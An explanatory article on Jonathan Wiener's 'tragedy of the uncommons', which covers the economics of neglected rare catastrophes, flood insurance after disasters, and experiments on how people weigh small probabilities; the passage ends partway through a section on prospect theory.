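# Neglect of rare catastrophes and the tragedy of the uncommons

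## What the tragedy of the uncommons is

The tragedy of the uncommons is the failure of societies to perceive and manage uncommons risks, which are catastrophes so rare and so large that a society cannot learn to manage them from repeated experience. The standard example is a large asteroid hitting the Earth, a danger that scientists understand fairly well but no human has experienced. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University who works on risk regulation, coined the phrase in 2005 in the *Book Reviews* of the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*, and developed it into a theory in his article *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016). The theory holds that people and governments neglect such risks, and that psychologists, economists and lawyers can study the causes.

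### Commons and uncommons

The name plays on the tragedy of the commons, which the biologist Garrett Hardin described in 1968. In his example, herders share a pasture. Each herder keeps the full value of an extra animal but bears only a small share of the damage from its grazing, so they all add animals until the grass is gone. Fisheries, forests and clean air can be ruined in the same way.

People who share a resource often avoid ruining it. They can see signs of strain, such as shrinking catches, rising prices and wells running low. Wiener's review drew on Elinor Ostrom and other students of shared resources to argue that users who see these signs can limit their use by watching one another, punishing cheats, setting quotas or taxing use. Whole countries have managed it too. The review's examples include the American Clean Air Act and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the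 chemicals known as CFCs.

One of the two books under review, Jared Diamond's *Collapse*, dealt with societies that had used up their forests and other resources without responding in time. The other was Richard Posner's *Catastrophe*. Posner was a federal appeals judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, a school better known for arguing against regulation. He examined four events that could end human life: a large asteroid impact, abrupt climate change, a particle accelerator accident and an attack with an engineered pathogen. His threshold for a catastrophe was so high that an influenza pandemic like that of 1918, which killed 20 to 40 million people, did not meet it.

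Wiener observed that risks of this kind may give no signal of gradually worsening scarcity. The event comes suddenly and leaves little or no chance to respond. Scientists can study the traces of past asteroid strikes and climate shifts, but they have no such evidence for the accelerator accident, in which a hypothetical clump of particles called a strangelet would convert the Earth into a small, dense lump.

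The two tragedies can overlap. Gradual warming gives plenty of signals, while an abrupt shift in the climate might give none. The Australian minister and economist Andrew Leigh also identified a commons problem within the tragedy of the uncommons, in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Human survival is a global public good. If one country pays to reduce the risk of extinction, every country benefits, so each has a reason to wait for the others. A bad season or two may prompt the users of a fishery to negotiate, but countries facing an uncommons risk get no such warning.

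### Three causes and two further claims

Eleven years after the review, Wiener's article named three main causes of neglect: unavailability, mass numbing and underdeterrence.

Unavailability is the reverse of the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Yudkowsky (2008) introduces the heuristic with a puzzle from the psychological literature about whether a random English word is more likely to start with R or to have R as its third letter. Most people wrongly choose the first letter, because "rope" comes to mind faster than "park". When people remember no example of an event, the same shortcut makes the event seem less likely than it is.

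Wiener uses the term "mass numbing" to describe how people's concern weakens as the number of potential victims grows. People can go to great lengths to help one endangered child whose name and face they know, but several billion deaths do not move them several billion times as much, and may move them less. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, connects this with research by the psychologist Paul Slovic and others, who found that empathy tends to focus on individual victims.

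Underdeterrence occurs when the law gives a company too little reason to be careful. The prospect of paying damages normally provides that reason, but it weakens once the possible harm exceeds everything the company owns, because bankruptcy limits what the company pays. It disappears if nobody would survive to sue. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil makes both points about AI developers in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and adds that no plausible insurance policy could cover such damages.

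The article also bases the case for precaution, meaning costly protection before anyone has proof of harm, on the inability to learn from experience. Defenders of precaution usually appeal to scientific uncertainty instead. Most new drugs have uncertain effects, for instance, but regulators can learn as they go by licensing a drug for a limited group, watching what happens, and then widening or withdrawing the licence. Wiener's 2020 essay recommends this kind of planned adaptation for many risks, but argues that it fails for existential catastrophes, which are too rare for regulators to learn from and too devastating for anyone to wait and see. This argument is narrower than the usual one because it gives little support to precaution against, say, a novel food additive, however uncertain its effects, if the harm would show itself in time for a ban.

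The public tends to be more alarmed than experts about familiar, vivid dangers. Wiener also expects the reverse for uncommons risks, which makes sense if experts can reason from models and geological records while the public has no episode to recall. Polls on AI now offer a way to test this prediction.

Wiener and Hamilton (2025), in *Interplanetary Risk Regulation*, discuss the tragedy of the uncommons alongside the tragedy of the commons and a "tragedy of complexity", in which action against one risk makes another worse. Brown and Cardiff-Hicks (2018), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, apply the same phrase to an unrelated idea, the inefficient use of resources that are short-lived and have no substitute.

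### A benchmark for neglect

Calling a risk neglected requires a standard for how much attention is enough. The usual standard is the expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, applied this to a tsunami like the one in the Indian Ocean in 2004. If such a tsunami happens once a century and kills 250,000 people, it kills 2,500 a year on average. Sirens, emergency broadcasts and teaching people the warning signs (tremors, a sudden retreat of the sea) would probably cost less than any reasonable valuation of the losses. Moving people away from the coast would save more lives, but in most places it would cost too much, because the yearly cost of protection has to be compared with the yearly expected loss, not with the full toll of one tsunami.

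Small yearly chances also add up. Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, notes that the US Army Corps of Engineers had put the annual probability of the New Orleans flood at 0.33%, which is almost 10% over thirty years.

Neglect means giving a risk less attention or protection than its expected loss justifies. Someone who studies a risk and concludes it is very unlikely has not neglected it, even if the conclusion is wrong. Outsiders find it hard to tell this judgment from neglect, because both end in inaction.

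Posner's book applied the yardstick to the end of humanity. He took the 6 billion people then alive, added an arbitrary 6 billion for future generations, and valued each life at $50,000:

12 billion lives × $50,000 = $600 trillion

If the chance of this loss is one in a million each year, the expected loss is $600 million a year, and eliminating the risk would be worth up to that much.

The $50,000 value per life is far below the roughly $7 million that American agencies were using to assess health regulations. Economists derive such values from what people pay to avoid small risks. If a million people each pay $7 to escape a one-in-a-million chance of death, they spend $7 million together and save, on average, one life. Wiener calculated that, at $7 million each, the lives of the 6 billion people then alive were worth $42 quadrillion, so removing the one-in-a-million chance in the original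 sum would be worth $42 billion a year. Including Posner's future generations raises this to $84 billion a year, 140 times the original figure.

Posner valued lives so low because he thought people would pay almost nothing to avoid very unlikely events. Parson (2007) was not persuaded, and explained why in *The Big One*, a review of the book. People should pay less to escape a smaller risk, but the value of life behind the payment should stay the same. Someone who would pay $5 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death should pay 50 cents to avoid a one-in-ten-million chance, and both payments value a life at $5 million. Posner instead cut the value of life itself, roughly a hundredfold, for any risk below one in a million. This has the strange result that, in his asteroid sums, a rock two kilometres across that kills 1.5 billion people causes five times the loss of a larger rock that kills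 everyone. The smaller rock is likely enough to escape the cut, so he values those lives at $2 million each, for a total loss of $3 quadrillion.

If people disregard small probabilities by mistake, a value of life based on that disregard will make the neglect look reasonable. Posner conceded that the disregard might be an error. He offered $50,000 as a minimum value of life, to show that precautions could pay for themselves even at that figure.

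Posner also worked backwards, dividing a year's spending on preventing a catastrophe by the loss it would cause to find the probability at which that spending would be about right. In a talk reported by the American magazine Reason, he put the cost of a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, this time using $7 million a life plus an allowance for suffering. Federal research to prevent such an attack cost $2 billion a year, which would be about right if the annual probability of the attack were one in 500,000.

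Posner put spending on asteroids at about $4 million a year. If an impact would cause a loss of $600 trillion, that spending matches an annual chance of roughly one in 150 million, not far from the estimated frequency of ten-kilometre impacts, one every 50 to 100 million years. By that measure the largest asteroids were not being neglected, though they were if each life is valued at $7 million. For the two-kilometre asteroid, the same $4 million matches an annual chance of one in 750 million, but the estimate Posner used was one in 250,000, which is three thousand times higher.

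Such a gap does not show how much should be spent. Parson pointed out that if no available measure can lower the probability of a catastrophe, the right amount to spend on preventing it is nothing. If a cheap measure removes the risk entirely, the right amount may be far below the expected loss. A catastrophe is therefore neglected only if people could take some protective step and have not taken it.

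Expected-value analysis also needs a credible probability. Posner assumed a one-in-ten-million annual chance that a collider at Brookhaven, a laboratory in New York State, would destroy the Earth. Over ten years of operation, he valued this risk at $500 million, which turned the project's net gain of $400 million into a net loss of $100 million. With the upper bound calculated by physicists at the European laboratory CERN, one in 500 million, the risk falls to $10 million and the project shows a net gain again. The method works fairly well for asteroids, which astronomers can count, but for colliders the result depends mostly on the assumed probability.

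Another weakness in the case for spending to prevent catastrophes is that it depends partly on how much future people count. Leigh notes that a discount rate of 5% a year makes one life today worth more than 8 billion lives five hundred years from now, a conclusion few would accept. But Leigh also cites the economist Charles Jones's model of existential risk from AI, some versions of which justify spending 1% of national income every year even if future generations count for nothing.

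### Wiener's cautions

This kind of arithmetic can justify almost anything if the harm is large enough, a problem Wiener recognized in his review. The number of catastrophes one can imagine grows as one considers lower probabilities, and it approaches infinity as the probability approaches zero. If extinction also counts as an infinite loss, each scenario carries an infinitesimal chance of an infinite harm, and nobody can rank them. Anyone who tries to solve this by separating the "real" dangers from the fanciful ones may discard some simply because they are improbable, which is the error Posner set out to correct.

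False alarms also do harm. Posner worried that they lull the public into inattention. Diamond thought some were unavoidable, since a warning system that never gives a false alarm will also miss some real dangers. People who raise the alarm may suffer for it. In ten studies with 5,342 participants, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024, *Crying wolf*) found that people were reluctant to warn about unlikely, large-scale risks. They expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasted resources if nothing happened. The same was true of local policymakers, AI researchers and legal experts, so even when experts worry more than the public, the public may not hear about it.

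Preventing one catastrophe can also cause another. Wiener imagined that an attempt to deflect an asteroid might break it into many smaller pieces that are more likely to hit, and that a tax on greenhouse gases might push the world towards an energy source with a small catastrophic risk of its own. He argued that it would be a mistake to protect against one neglected risk while ignoring the risks of the protection. In his 2020 essay, he calls these catastrophe–catastrophe trade-offs and says regulators tend to overlook side effects because agencies have a single mission and narrow legal powers, specialists work in separate institutions, and the people who would bear the side effects often have no voice. According to a research summary from the American Economic Association, economists usually evaluate a telescope or a deflection scheme against the asteroid risk alone, when they should weigh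 all the potential catastrophes together.

The review also raises a doubt about the premise, since rarity alone does not guarantee neglect. Slovic, Elke Weber and other researchers had found that people sometimes neglect routine risks and overstate rare ones that they dread.

### Six explanations

Knowing that a government has done little about asteroids or pandemics is not enough to explain why, because neglect looks much the same whatever its cause. Wiener's three causes are possible explanations, and researchers who study risk and politics have added others. The table lists six explanations, each with a prediction that could distinguish it from the others.

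| Explanation | What it holds | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|---|
| Missing memories | People judge an event with no remembered example to be less likely than it is. | Protection jumps after a disaster and then fades with memory, although the danger has not changed. |
| Disregard of probability | People react to how bad an outcome is with little regard to how likely it is, so they either ignore a small risk or overpay to avoid it. | A tenfold change in the probability barely alters what people will pay, and their offers bunch at nothing and at far too much. |
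| Insensitivity to numbers | People value preventing a harm almost the same whatever the number of victims, and may even care less as the number grows. | At a constant probability, concern stays flat or falls as the possible toll rises from thousands to billions. |
| Short political terms | Politicians gain little from protection that pays off after they have left office. | Officials who rate a risk correctly still put off preparing for it, and do more when the benefit will show before the next election. |
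| No affected constituency | The people whom a policy would save do not know who they are, or are not yet born, so nobody organises to demand it. | Of two equally large risks, the one with identifiable victims wins more protection, however long politicians serve. |
| Weak liability | Companies take too little care when the damages could exceed all they own or when nobody would be left to sue. | Care improves when the law makes companies pay or insure, even if nobody's view of the danger has changed. |

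The first three are psychological and would lose their force in a population that calculated expected losses. The other three would remain, because a minister, a voter and a company director could all have the odds exactly right and still do nothing about a risk when the burden of reducing it falls on them and the benefit goes to someone else. Better information might correct a failure of memory, but it would not change the incentives of a company that can go bankrupt.

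Several of the explanations can hold at once, and some overlap. Leigh remarks that future people cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue, which leaves them with neither a constituency nor a legal remedy. Victims who are alive and know who they are can have a constituency but may still lack an adequate legal remedy. Residents near a nuclear plant, for example, can organise, but its operator may be unable to pay for the worst accident.

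Nobody can test these claims on extinctions, so the evidence has to come from floods, epidemics, reactor accidents and laboratory experiments. Disasters of this size leave survivors, and Wiener accepts that societies can learn from regional catastrophes. Neglect of them should therefore be milder than neglect of a true uncommons risk. If memory fades within a few years even among people whose own street has flooded, concern about an event that no one has ever seen seems unlikely to last.

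## Flood insurance: how fast a disaster is forgotten

American homeowners decide every year whether to buy flood insurance, so the number of policies in a town roughly measures how long a flood stays on people's minds. If the availability heuristic explains the neglect of rare disasters, sales should jump after a flood and then fall as the memory fades, even though the river is as dangerous as before.

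In *Availability*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed the availability heuristic and tested it in ten experiments. In one, volunteers listened to a recording of 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 listeners asked whether their list held more men or more women, 80 wrongly picked the sex with the famous names. Other listeners, who tried to write the names down, remembered on average 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. People seemed to judge how many men and women were on the list by how many of each they could recall.

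The shortcut usually works, because common things tend to be easier to remember than rare ones. It works less well for dangers people have not faced. Tversky and Kahneman quoted the geographer Robert Kates, who studied flood plains in 1962 and described the people there as "very much prisoners of their experience". They seemed not to worry about losses greater than those from floods they had seen recently.

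### Insurance sales after a flood

Justin Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance across the United States to see how a flood changes people's beliefs about future floods. American flood insurance suits this purpose because ordinary home insurance excludes flood damage, so a household that wants cover must buy a separate policy. The federal government sets the price and does not raise it for a house that has just flooded. Public maps show where each property lies relative to the flood plain. Some mortgage holders must insure by law, but enforcement is weak, and Gallagher calculated that 97% of policyholders had bought by choice.

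Gallagher used freedom-of-information requests to obtain the number of policies in every community from 1980 to 2007, and matched them with floods for which the president had declared a disaster. For the years from 1990, Gallagher also used more than 800,000 records of payments for public damage to identify which communities in a disaster county had flooded. Gallagher then compared each community's policies per person with the number in the year before its flood, after allowing for lasting differences between communities and for trends within each state.

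Sales of flood insurance showed no trend before a flood. They rose by 8% in the year of the flood and stood 9% above the starting level a year later. Then they declined steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish them from the level before the flood. When a second flood hit the same town, the pattern repeated. Sales jumped by about the same amount regardless of how costly the flood was.

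These percentages are relative, so a town with 100 policies would have gone up to 109. The increase is small compared with the number of households that have no policy. *InsurAgent* (2025), a paper on simulating insurance decisions, cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the federal programme covers 18% of properties in high-risk flood zones and 4% outside them. A 9% rise in the number of policies in high-risk zones would add fewer than two insured properties in every hundred.

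Gallagher also found that insurance sales rose in towns that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded town. The rise was about 3%, a third of the rise in flooded towns, and sales stayed higher for about six years. Local stations in markets with a flood broadcast more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations elsewhere. These markets can be huge (the one around Minneapolis stretches more than 400 miles), but a town's distance from the flood made no difference to its rise in sales. It also made no difference whether the flooded county had a flood history like the viewers' own, although a flood in a similar place should tell them more about their own risk. Viewers apparently responded to being reminded of floods and paid little attention to how relevant the reminder was.

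### A homeowner who forgets nothing

A jump in sales after a flood is not necessarily a mistake. A flood is evidence about how often floods happen, and a Bayesian, meaning someone who revises beliefs by the rules of probability, would also raise their estimate. Gallagher therefore asked whether such a person would raise it as much, and lower it again as quickly, as American homeowners did. For a Bayesian who counts every past year equally, the estimated chance of a flood next year is:

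(S + α) / (t + α + β)

Here S is the number of floods in t years of records. The numbers α and β represent the person's initial opinion, as if the person had already seen α years with a flood and β years without one.

Suppose that α is 1 and β is 9, and that a town has had five floods in fifty years. The estimate is 6/60, or 10%. If another flood comes in the fifty-first year, the estimate becomes 7/61, compared with 6/61 if the year had been dry, so the new flood adds 1.6 percentage points. Nine dry years later it still adds 1.4 points. The effect is small because the record is long, and it fades slowly because a Bayesian never discards old data.

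Now suppose that people give each year only 80% as much weight as the year after it. Fifty years of records then count for no more than about five years. The new flood adds 6.7 percentage points, four times as much as before, but nine years later its contribution has shrunk to 0.9 points.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Gallagher ran both kinds of model on the actual flood history of American counties from 1958 to 2007. The Bayesian model that weighted every year equally generally predicted too small a response to a new flood, and too slow a decline afterwards, to match the insurance data. The best fit always came from a model that gave older floods less weight. Giving them less weight can be sensible if the danger is changing, but Gallagher assumed that it was constant over this period, as the federal programme did, and found no evidence that a flood in one year made another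 more likely in the next.

Turnover in a town's population could also explain why sales fall back after a flood. Gallagher had only community totals and could not tell whether a lapsed policy belonged to someone who had forgotten the flood or someone who had moved away. A model in which households count only the floods since they arrived, with migration at the national average of 5.5% a year, could match the data without any forgetting. The evidence for this account is mixed. Sales fell back faster in growing towns, which have more newcomers, than in shrinking ones. But if newcomers with short histories were driving the pattern, sales should also have jumped more after a flood in counties with high migration, and they did not.

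Whether people forget or move away, the town loses what it learned from the flood, even though official maps summarise the risk. In an article for the London School of Economics, Gallagher contrasted floods with a cluster of cancer cases that another economist had studied. People's beliefs about the cancer risk did fit the standard Bayesian model, but all the cases had occurred within three years. Homeowners seem to find it harder to use evidence spread over decades, and any evidence about an uncommons risk would be spread over far longer.

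### Aid rules, prices and Hurricane Sandy

Later research suggests that forgetting may not be the only reason people drop flood insurance after a disaster. The economist Carolyn Kousky found in 2017 that sales were 7% to 14% higher a year after a major storm and back to normal after three years. Kousky attributed most of the rise to a rule that people who accept federal disaster aid must hold flood insurance for at least three years. If households buy a policy to qualify for aid and drop it when the obligation ends, the rise and fall in sales is weak evidence that they forgot the disaster.

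Petkov and Ortega (2025), in *Learning from experience*, examined this possibility in New York, which Hurricane Sandy struck in October 2012. Inside the official flood zone, where the government estimates the yearly chance of a flood at 1% or more, insurance rose sharply after the storm, but the increase vanished after three years. Just outside the zone, where no law requires insurance, the increase lasted a decade or more. From the types of policy people bought, Petkov and Ortega concluded that the aid rule explained the brief rise inside the zone, while residents outside it had changed their minds about the danger. About 30% of the buildings within 250 metres of the zone had flooded, many possibly for the first time.

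People outside the zone bought much less insurance until they had a flood to remember, which supports the availability account. They did not forget it within a few years, though, and this weakens the account's claim that memories of a disaster fade quickly. Their policies were cheap, which may have helped them stay insured. Some people inside the zone may also have become more worried but been unable to afford to keep their policies.

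Gallagher also found that insurance sales rose and then faded in dry towns that learned of floods from television. The aid rule does not explain this, because residents of these towns had no damage and so no reason to buy insurance as a condition of aid. This is probably the best evidence for availability in the American data.

Studies of house prices disagree about whether a flood lowers the value of homes it didn't damage. Many earlier studies found that it does. *Floods do not sink prices, historical memory does* (2025), a study of Italian house prices, found that homes hit by a recent flood lost value for some months, but that the prices of homes that escaped barely changed. Italian buyers may have already taken the known danger into account, so a new flood would teach them little. The study covered only the first fifteen months after the flood.

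*Temporal Dynamics of Social Media Impact on Flood Insurance Take‐Up* (Veigel, Kreibich and colleagues, 2026) examines whether social media had an effect like television's in American counties between 2014 and 2018. Where people posted less than usual during a disaster, they were also less likely to take out insurance, as availability would suggest. After the flood, however, less posting was associated with more insurance. The overall effect was modest, and because these are correlations, the posts may reflect existing concern.

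Insurance is also an imperfect measure of neglect. Gallagher notes that most homeowners paid 30% to 40% more than their expected flood damage, to cover the programme's running costs. A household that cared only about its average losses would have done better without a policy. But most people buy insurance to avoid ruin, and most researchers think too few Americans are covered. Price also affects whether people buy coverage. Harris (2025), in *Flood insurance costs are rising. Florida keeps paying, other states drop it*, reported on a study suggesting that hundreds of thousands of Americans had dropped or declined flood insurance after the government raised its rates.

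Howard Kunreuther, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, spent decades studying why households in dangerous places go uninsured. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, which he co-wrote, describes the decision whether to buy insurance as a choice between a certain cost and the chance of a much larger one, and says that relatively few people in flood-prone parts of the United States buy it voluntarily. Kunreuther thought that people look only a short way ahead, expect to escape harm and prefer to leave things as they are. *Flood risk and the U.S. housing market* adds that many may wrongly expect the government to pay for most of their losses. Resources for the Future's *Perspectives on Flood Insurance Demand Outside the 100-Year Floodplain* reports that more than two-thirds of the buildings that flooded in Hurricanes Sandy, Harvey and Irma were uninsured, and that some observers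 blame official maps for suggesting that everyone outside the flood zone is safe.

None of these further explanations depends on fading memory. Multi-year or automatically renewing contracts, a remedy that Gallagher discusses, would address several of them at once, because a household that insured after a flood would stay insured without doing anything.

### The arithmetic of missing experience

Even people with perfect memories may have nothing to remember. If a disaster has probability p each year, and one year does not affect the next, the chance of seeing none in n years is:

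(1 − p)ⁿ

| Yearly chance of the event | Years of experience | Chance of never having seen it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 30 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60 | 94% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 60 | 99.99% |

About 74% of households that spend thirty years on land with a 1% yearly chance of flooding will never see a flood there. (This is an average over many places, since a flood usually hits neighbours together.) The other 26% will see at least one flood in thirty years, more than three times the true rate of one per hundred years. If everyone judged by experience alone, most people would underestimate the danger and the rest would greatly overestimate it.

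Forgetting and moving house both reduce the experience people can draw on. Someone who considers only the last nine years, about as long as the effect in Gallagher's study lasted, has a 91% chance of finding no flood. For an event that comes once in a thousand years, 94% of people with sixty years of perfect memory would have no example to recall. No living person can have seen human extinction, whatever its probability.

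The same formula suggests a better way to describe the danger. Insurance Journal's *How to Increase Flood Insurance Take-Up Using Behavioral Economics Insights* (2021) relays a recommendation, from a study of New York homeowners after Sandy, to describe "a 1-in-100-year flood" as a greater than one-in-five chance of flooding over the next 25 years. The two descriptions are equivalent, since 1 − 0.99²⁵ is about 22%, but people who hear the first tend to assume that the flood will not come in their lifetime.

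### Learning by experience and learning by description

Psychologists can reproduce this lack of experience in a laboratory. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students choices between two gambles. Half read the possible results and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each gamble, and could press each as often as they liked. Every press showed one result drawn at random. When they felt they had seen enough, they chose which one to play for real money.

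One of the choices resembled buying insurance. Students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32 points, an expected loss of 3.2. The certain loss was accepted by 64% of those who read the description and 28% of those who had pressed the buttons. Across the six choices in the experiment, people who learned from experience behaved as if they gave rare events less weight than their probabilities warranted, while people who read descriptions behaved as if they gave such events more.

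Small samples explain much of the difference. The students typically pressed the buttons about fifteen times in total before choosing. If 1,000 people each draw twenty times from a gamble in which the rare result has a 10% chance, about 392 of them will see it once or not at all, and about 323 will see it more than the expected two times. In the insurance-like choice, 12 of the 25 students who learned by sampling had seen the large loss less often than its probability implied. All 12 gambled, compared with six of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected.

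The results in the second half of a student's presses also predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. This resembles the extra weight that Gallagher's best-fitting model gives to recent years, although the students made their choices within a single session.

Other psychologists objected that the people pressing buttons may weigh probabilities normally but have seen an unrepresentative sample. Barron and Ursino argued in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013) that unrepresentative samples were not the full explanation. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, later combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. On average, choices differed by 9.7 percentage points between people who learned the odds from experience and those who read a description.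 The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain, as in buying insurance, and by the same measure it nearly disappeared when both were risky. Small samples were the largest cause, but some of the gap remained after the researchers had almost eliminated sampling error.

"Rare" in this research means a probability of 20% or less, and 20% would be a very high yearly chance of a catastrophe. Wulff and colleagues found that the gap widened for rarer events when one option was certain, so the effect may well be stronger for floods. Nobody has tested the effect at a probability of one in a million.

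### An event known only from description

The laboratory results might not apply to a civilisation-ending asteroid, even though people can know about one only from what others tell them. Applied to asteroids, the results might suggest that people would worry too much, which is the opposite of what Wiener's theory predicts. But the students in these experiments read exact probabilities, had no other information and chose immediately. Someone who reads a real warning about asteroids has also lived for decades without being hit by one, and may count those years as evidence that the risk is small.

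Experiments in which people are told the odds and also see the outcomes suggest that uneventful experience can outweigh the description. In one, people chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of losing 20. They knew the odds and at first tended to prefer the certain loss, but after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds they switched to the gamble. People may likewise come to disregard a warning about a once-in-a-thousand-years event after a few uneventful years, although those years are almost no evidence against it.

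An event can also be available because people can imagine how it would happen. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when people regard an event as unique, they try to construct a story that leads to it. The event seems probable if one compelling story comes to mind, and very unlikely or impossible if no reasonable story does. They thought a film about an accidental nuclear war could make such a war seem more likely to viewers.

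In *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) describes an experiment with an invented disease. Students read that it was spreading on their campus, then imagined and described having it for three weeks. Some read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as muscle aches and severe headaches, and others about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Students in the first group thought they were much more likely to catch the disease, although neither group had any memory of it. By the same reasoning, people should find it easier to fear an asteroid than a strangelet, whatever the odds of each, because an asteroid is easier to picture.

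In The New Republic's *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein pointed out that remembering how officials exaggerated earlier dangers can also lead people to decide that there is nothing to fear this time. He suggested that some residents of New Orleans had reasoned this way before Hurricane Katrina, and recommended reminding people of cases in which things did go wrong. This is possible for hurricanes, but not for a catastrophe without precedent, for which people can remember only false alarms.

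People can still act against a danger they have no memory of, though. Sunstein expected the lack of memories to hold back action on climate change, because its worst harms lay in the future, and was puzzled that European governments would accept costly limits on emissions. He argued that people also judge roughly what a precaution would cost and achieve. Many Europeans thought the limits were worth the cost, while many Americans expected to lose far more than they gained.

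## Experiments on small probabilities: ignored or overpaid for

In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) described a habit he called probability neglect, in which people barely consider how likely a danger is. This differs from relying on the availability heuristic, where people try to judge the likelihood but do so badly. Caution could explain why a person would pay $100 to escape a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $900, although the expected loss is only 90 cents. It does not explain why someone would also pay $100 if the chance were one in 100,000.

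Disregarding probability can lead to panic or indifference. People who think only about the outcome may pay far too much to avoid a remote danger, but Sunstein notes that they may also treat a risk as nonexistent even when the chance of harm over a lifetime is considerable. Knowing that people disregard probability is therefore not enough to predict whether they will do too little or too much about asteroids.

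### The price of avoiding an electric shock

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, tested whether emotion makes people less sensitive to probability. They asked some participants how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical experiment with some chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. They asked others the same question about a chance of losing $20. The median offer to avoid the cash loss was $1 when its probability was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For the shock, the median offers were $7 and $10.

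Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, report that the median offer to avoid a certain shock was $19.86. Raising the probability from 1% to 99% added $3 to the median offer, while the last percentage point added almost $10. People seem to have distinguished between a possible shock and a certain one, but to have largely ignored whether a possible shock was unlikely or nearly certain.

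Rottenstreich and Hsee attributed this to feelings. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) likewise argued that emotional reactions to a danger often differ from people's reasoned assessment of it. Sunstein cites experiments from that review in which people waited through a countdown for a real shock. Their bodies reacted more strongly when they expected a stronger shock, but the probability of receiving it made no difference.

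*Valuing Money and Things* instead attributes the pattern to the difficulty of combining a probability with an outcome that has no number attached. It is easy to work out 1% of $20, but harder to put a figure on 1% of a shock. If this is right, people could disregard the probability of a catastrophe without fear or any other feeling about it.

The evidence that emotion is responsible has also weakened. In another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% preferred the kiss, but when the chance of getting it was only 1%, 70% did. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated this with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 51% preferring the kiss when it was certain and 47% when the chance was 1%. FORRT's online atlas of replications, *Money, Kisses,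 and Electric Shocks*, lists no other attempt to repeat the 2001 work.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein ran a variation on the shock experiment with students at Harvard Law School. They asked how much money students would demand to accept a shock, and promised to go ahead if the demand was below a price they had set. For a shock straight after class, the median demand was $50 whether the shock was certain or had a 1% chance. For a shock a year later, the medians were $100 and $50, which was not a statistically significant difference. Each group had only 12 to 23 students and a few students demanded enormous sums, so a moderate effect of probability could have gone undetected, though probably not a hundredfold one.

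### Arsenic in drinking water

Sunstein based a more realistic test on a decision the US Environmental Protection Agency was then facing about arsenic in tap water. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk. For some the risk was one in a million, and for others one in 100,000. Half of each group also read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and would eat away at the internal organs. Zeckhauser and Sunstein later repeated the experiment with 67 students at Harvard. The table shows the average offers.

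| Students and description | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 | Second offer divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain | $71 | $194 | 2.7 |
| Chicago, vivid | $133 | $241 | 1.8 |
| Harvard, plain | $59 | $241 | 4.1 |
| Harvard, vivid | $212 | $250 | 1.2 |

Removing a risk ten times as large should be worth about ten times as much, but no group's offers came close to that ratio. At Chicago, the difference in results between the plain and vivid descriptions was not statistically significant. At Harvard, students who read the plain description offered significantly more to remove the larger risk, while those who read the vivid one offered about the same for both.

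The answer sheet may have exaggerated the overpayment. Students had to tick $0, $25, $50, $100, $200, $400, or $800 or more. At the $7 million per life that American agencies were using, removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $7, so students could only offer nothing or at least three times too much. The limited choices would also make the offers for the two risks look more alike than they were. They do not explain the effect of the vivid description, because everyone had the same sheet.

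Other experiments that Sunstein cites had similar results. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found that people would pay the same average insurance premium against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. Each person saw only one of the three risks, which probably looked small on its own. Even when people see several risks together, they adjust their offers less than one might expect. In one survey, more than 40% of respondents offered the same amount despite a large change in the probability of death. In another, people would pay only 20% more to lower their risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000.

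All these offers were hypothetical, and Sunstein expected people to do better in markets. Riskier jobs tend to pay more, and car prices reflect differences in safety. A few attentive buyers or workers can change the price for everyone else. Nobody buys protection from an asteroid in a market, and most uncommons risks lack this correction for the same reason.

### How prospect theory weights a small chance

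Prospect theory is Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. It holds that people act as if they had replaced each probability with a different number, called a decision weight. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave a formula for the weight:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

Here p is the stated probability and g measures the distortion. If g is 1, the weight equals the probability. To estimate g, Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between gambles and certain amounts, and so found the certain amount that each student valued the same as each gamble. For losses, the median g was 0.69.

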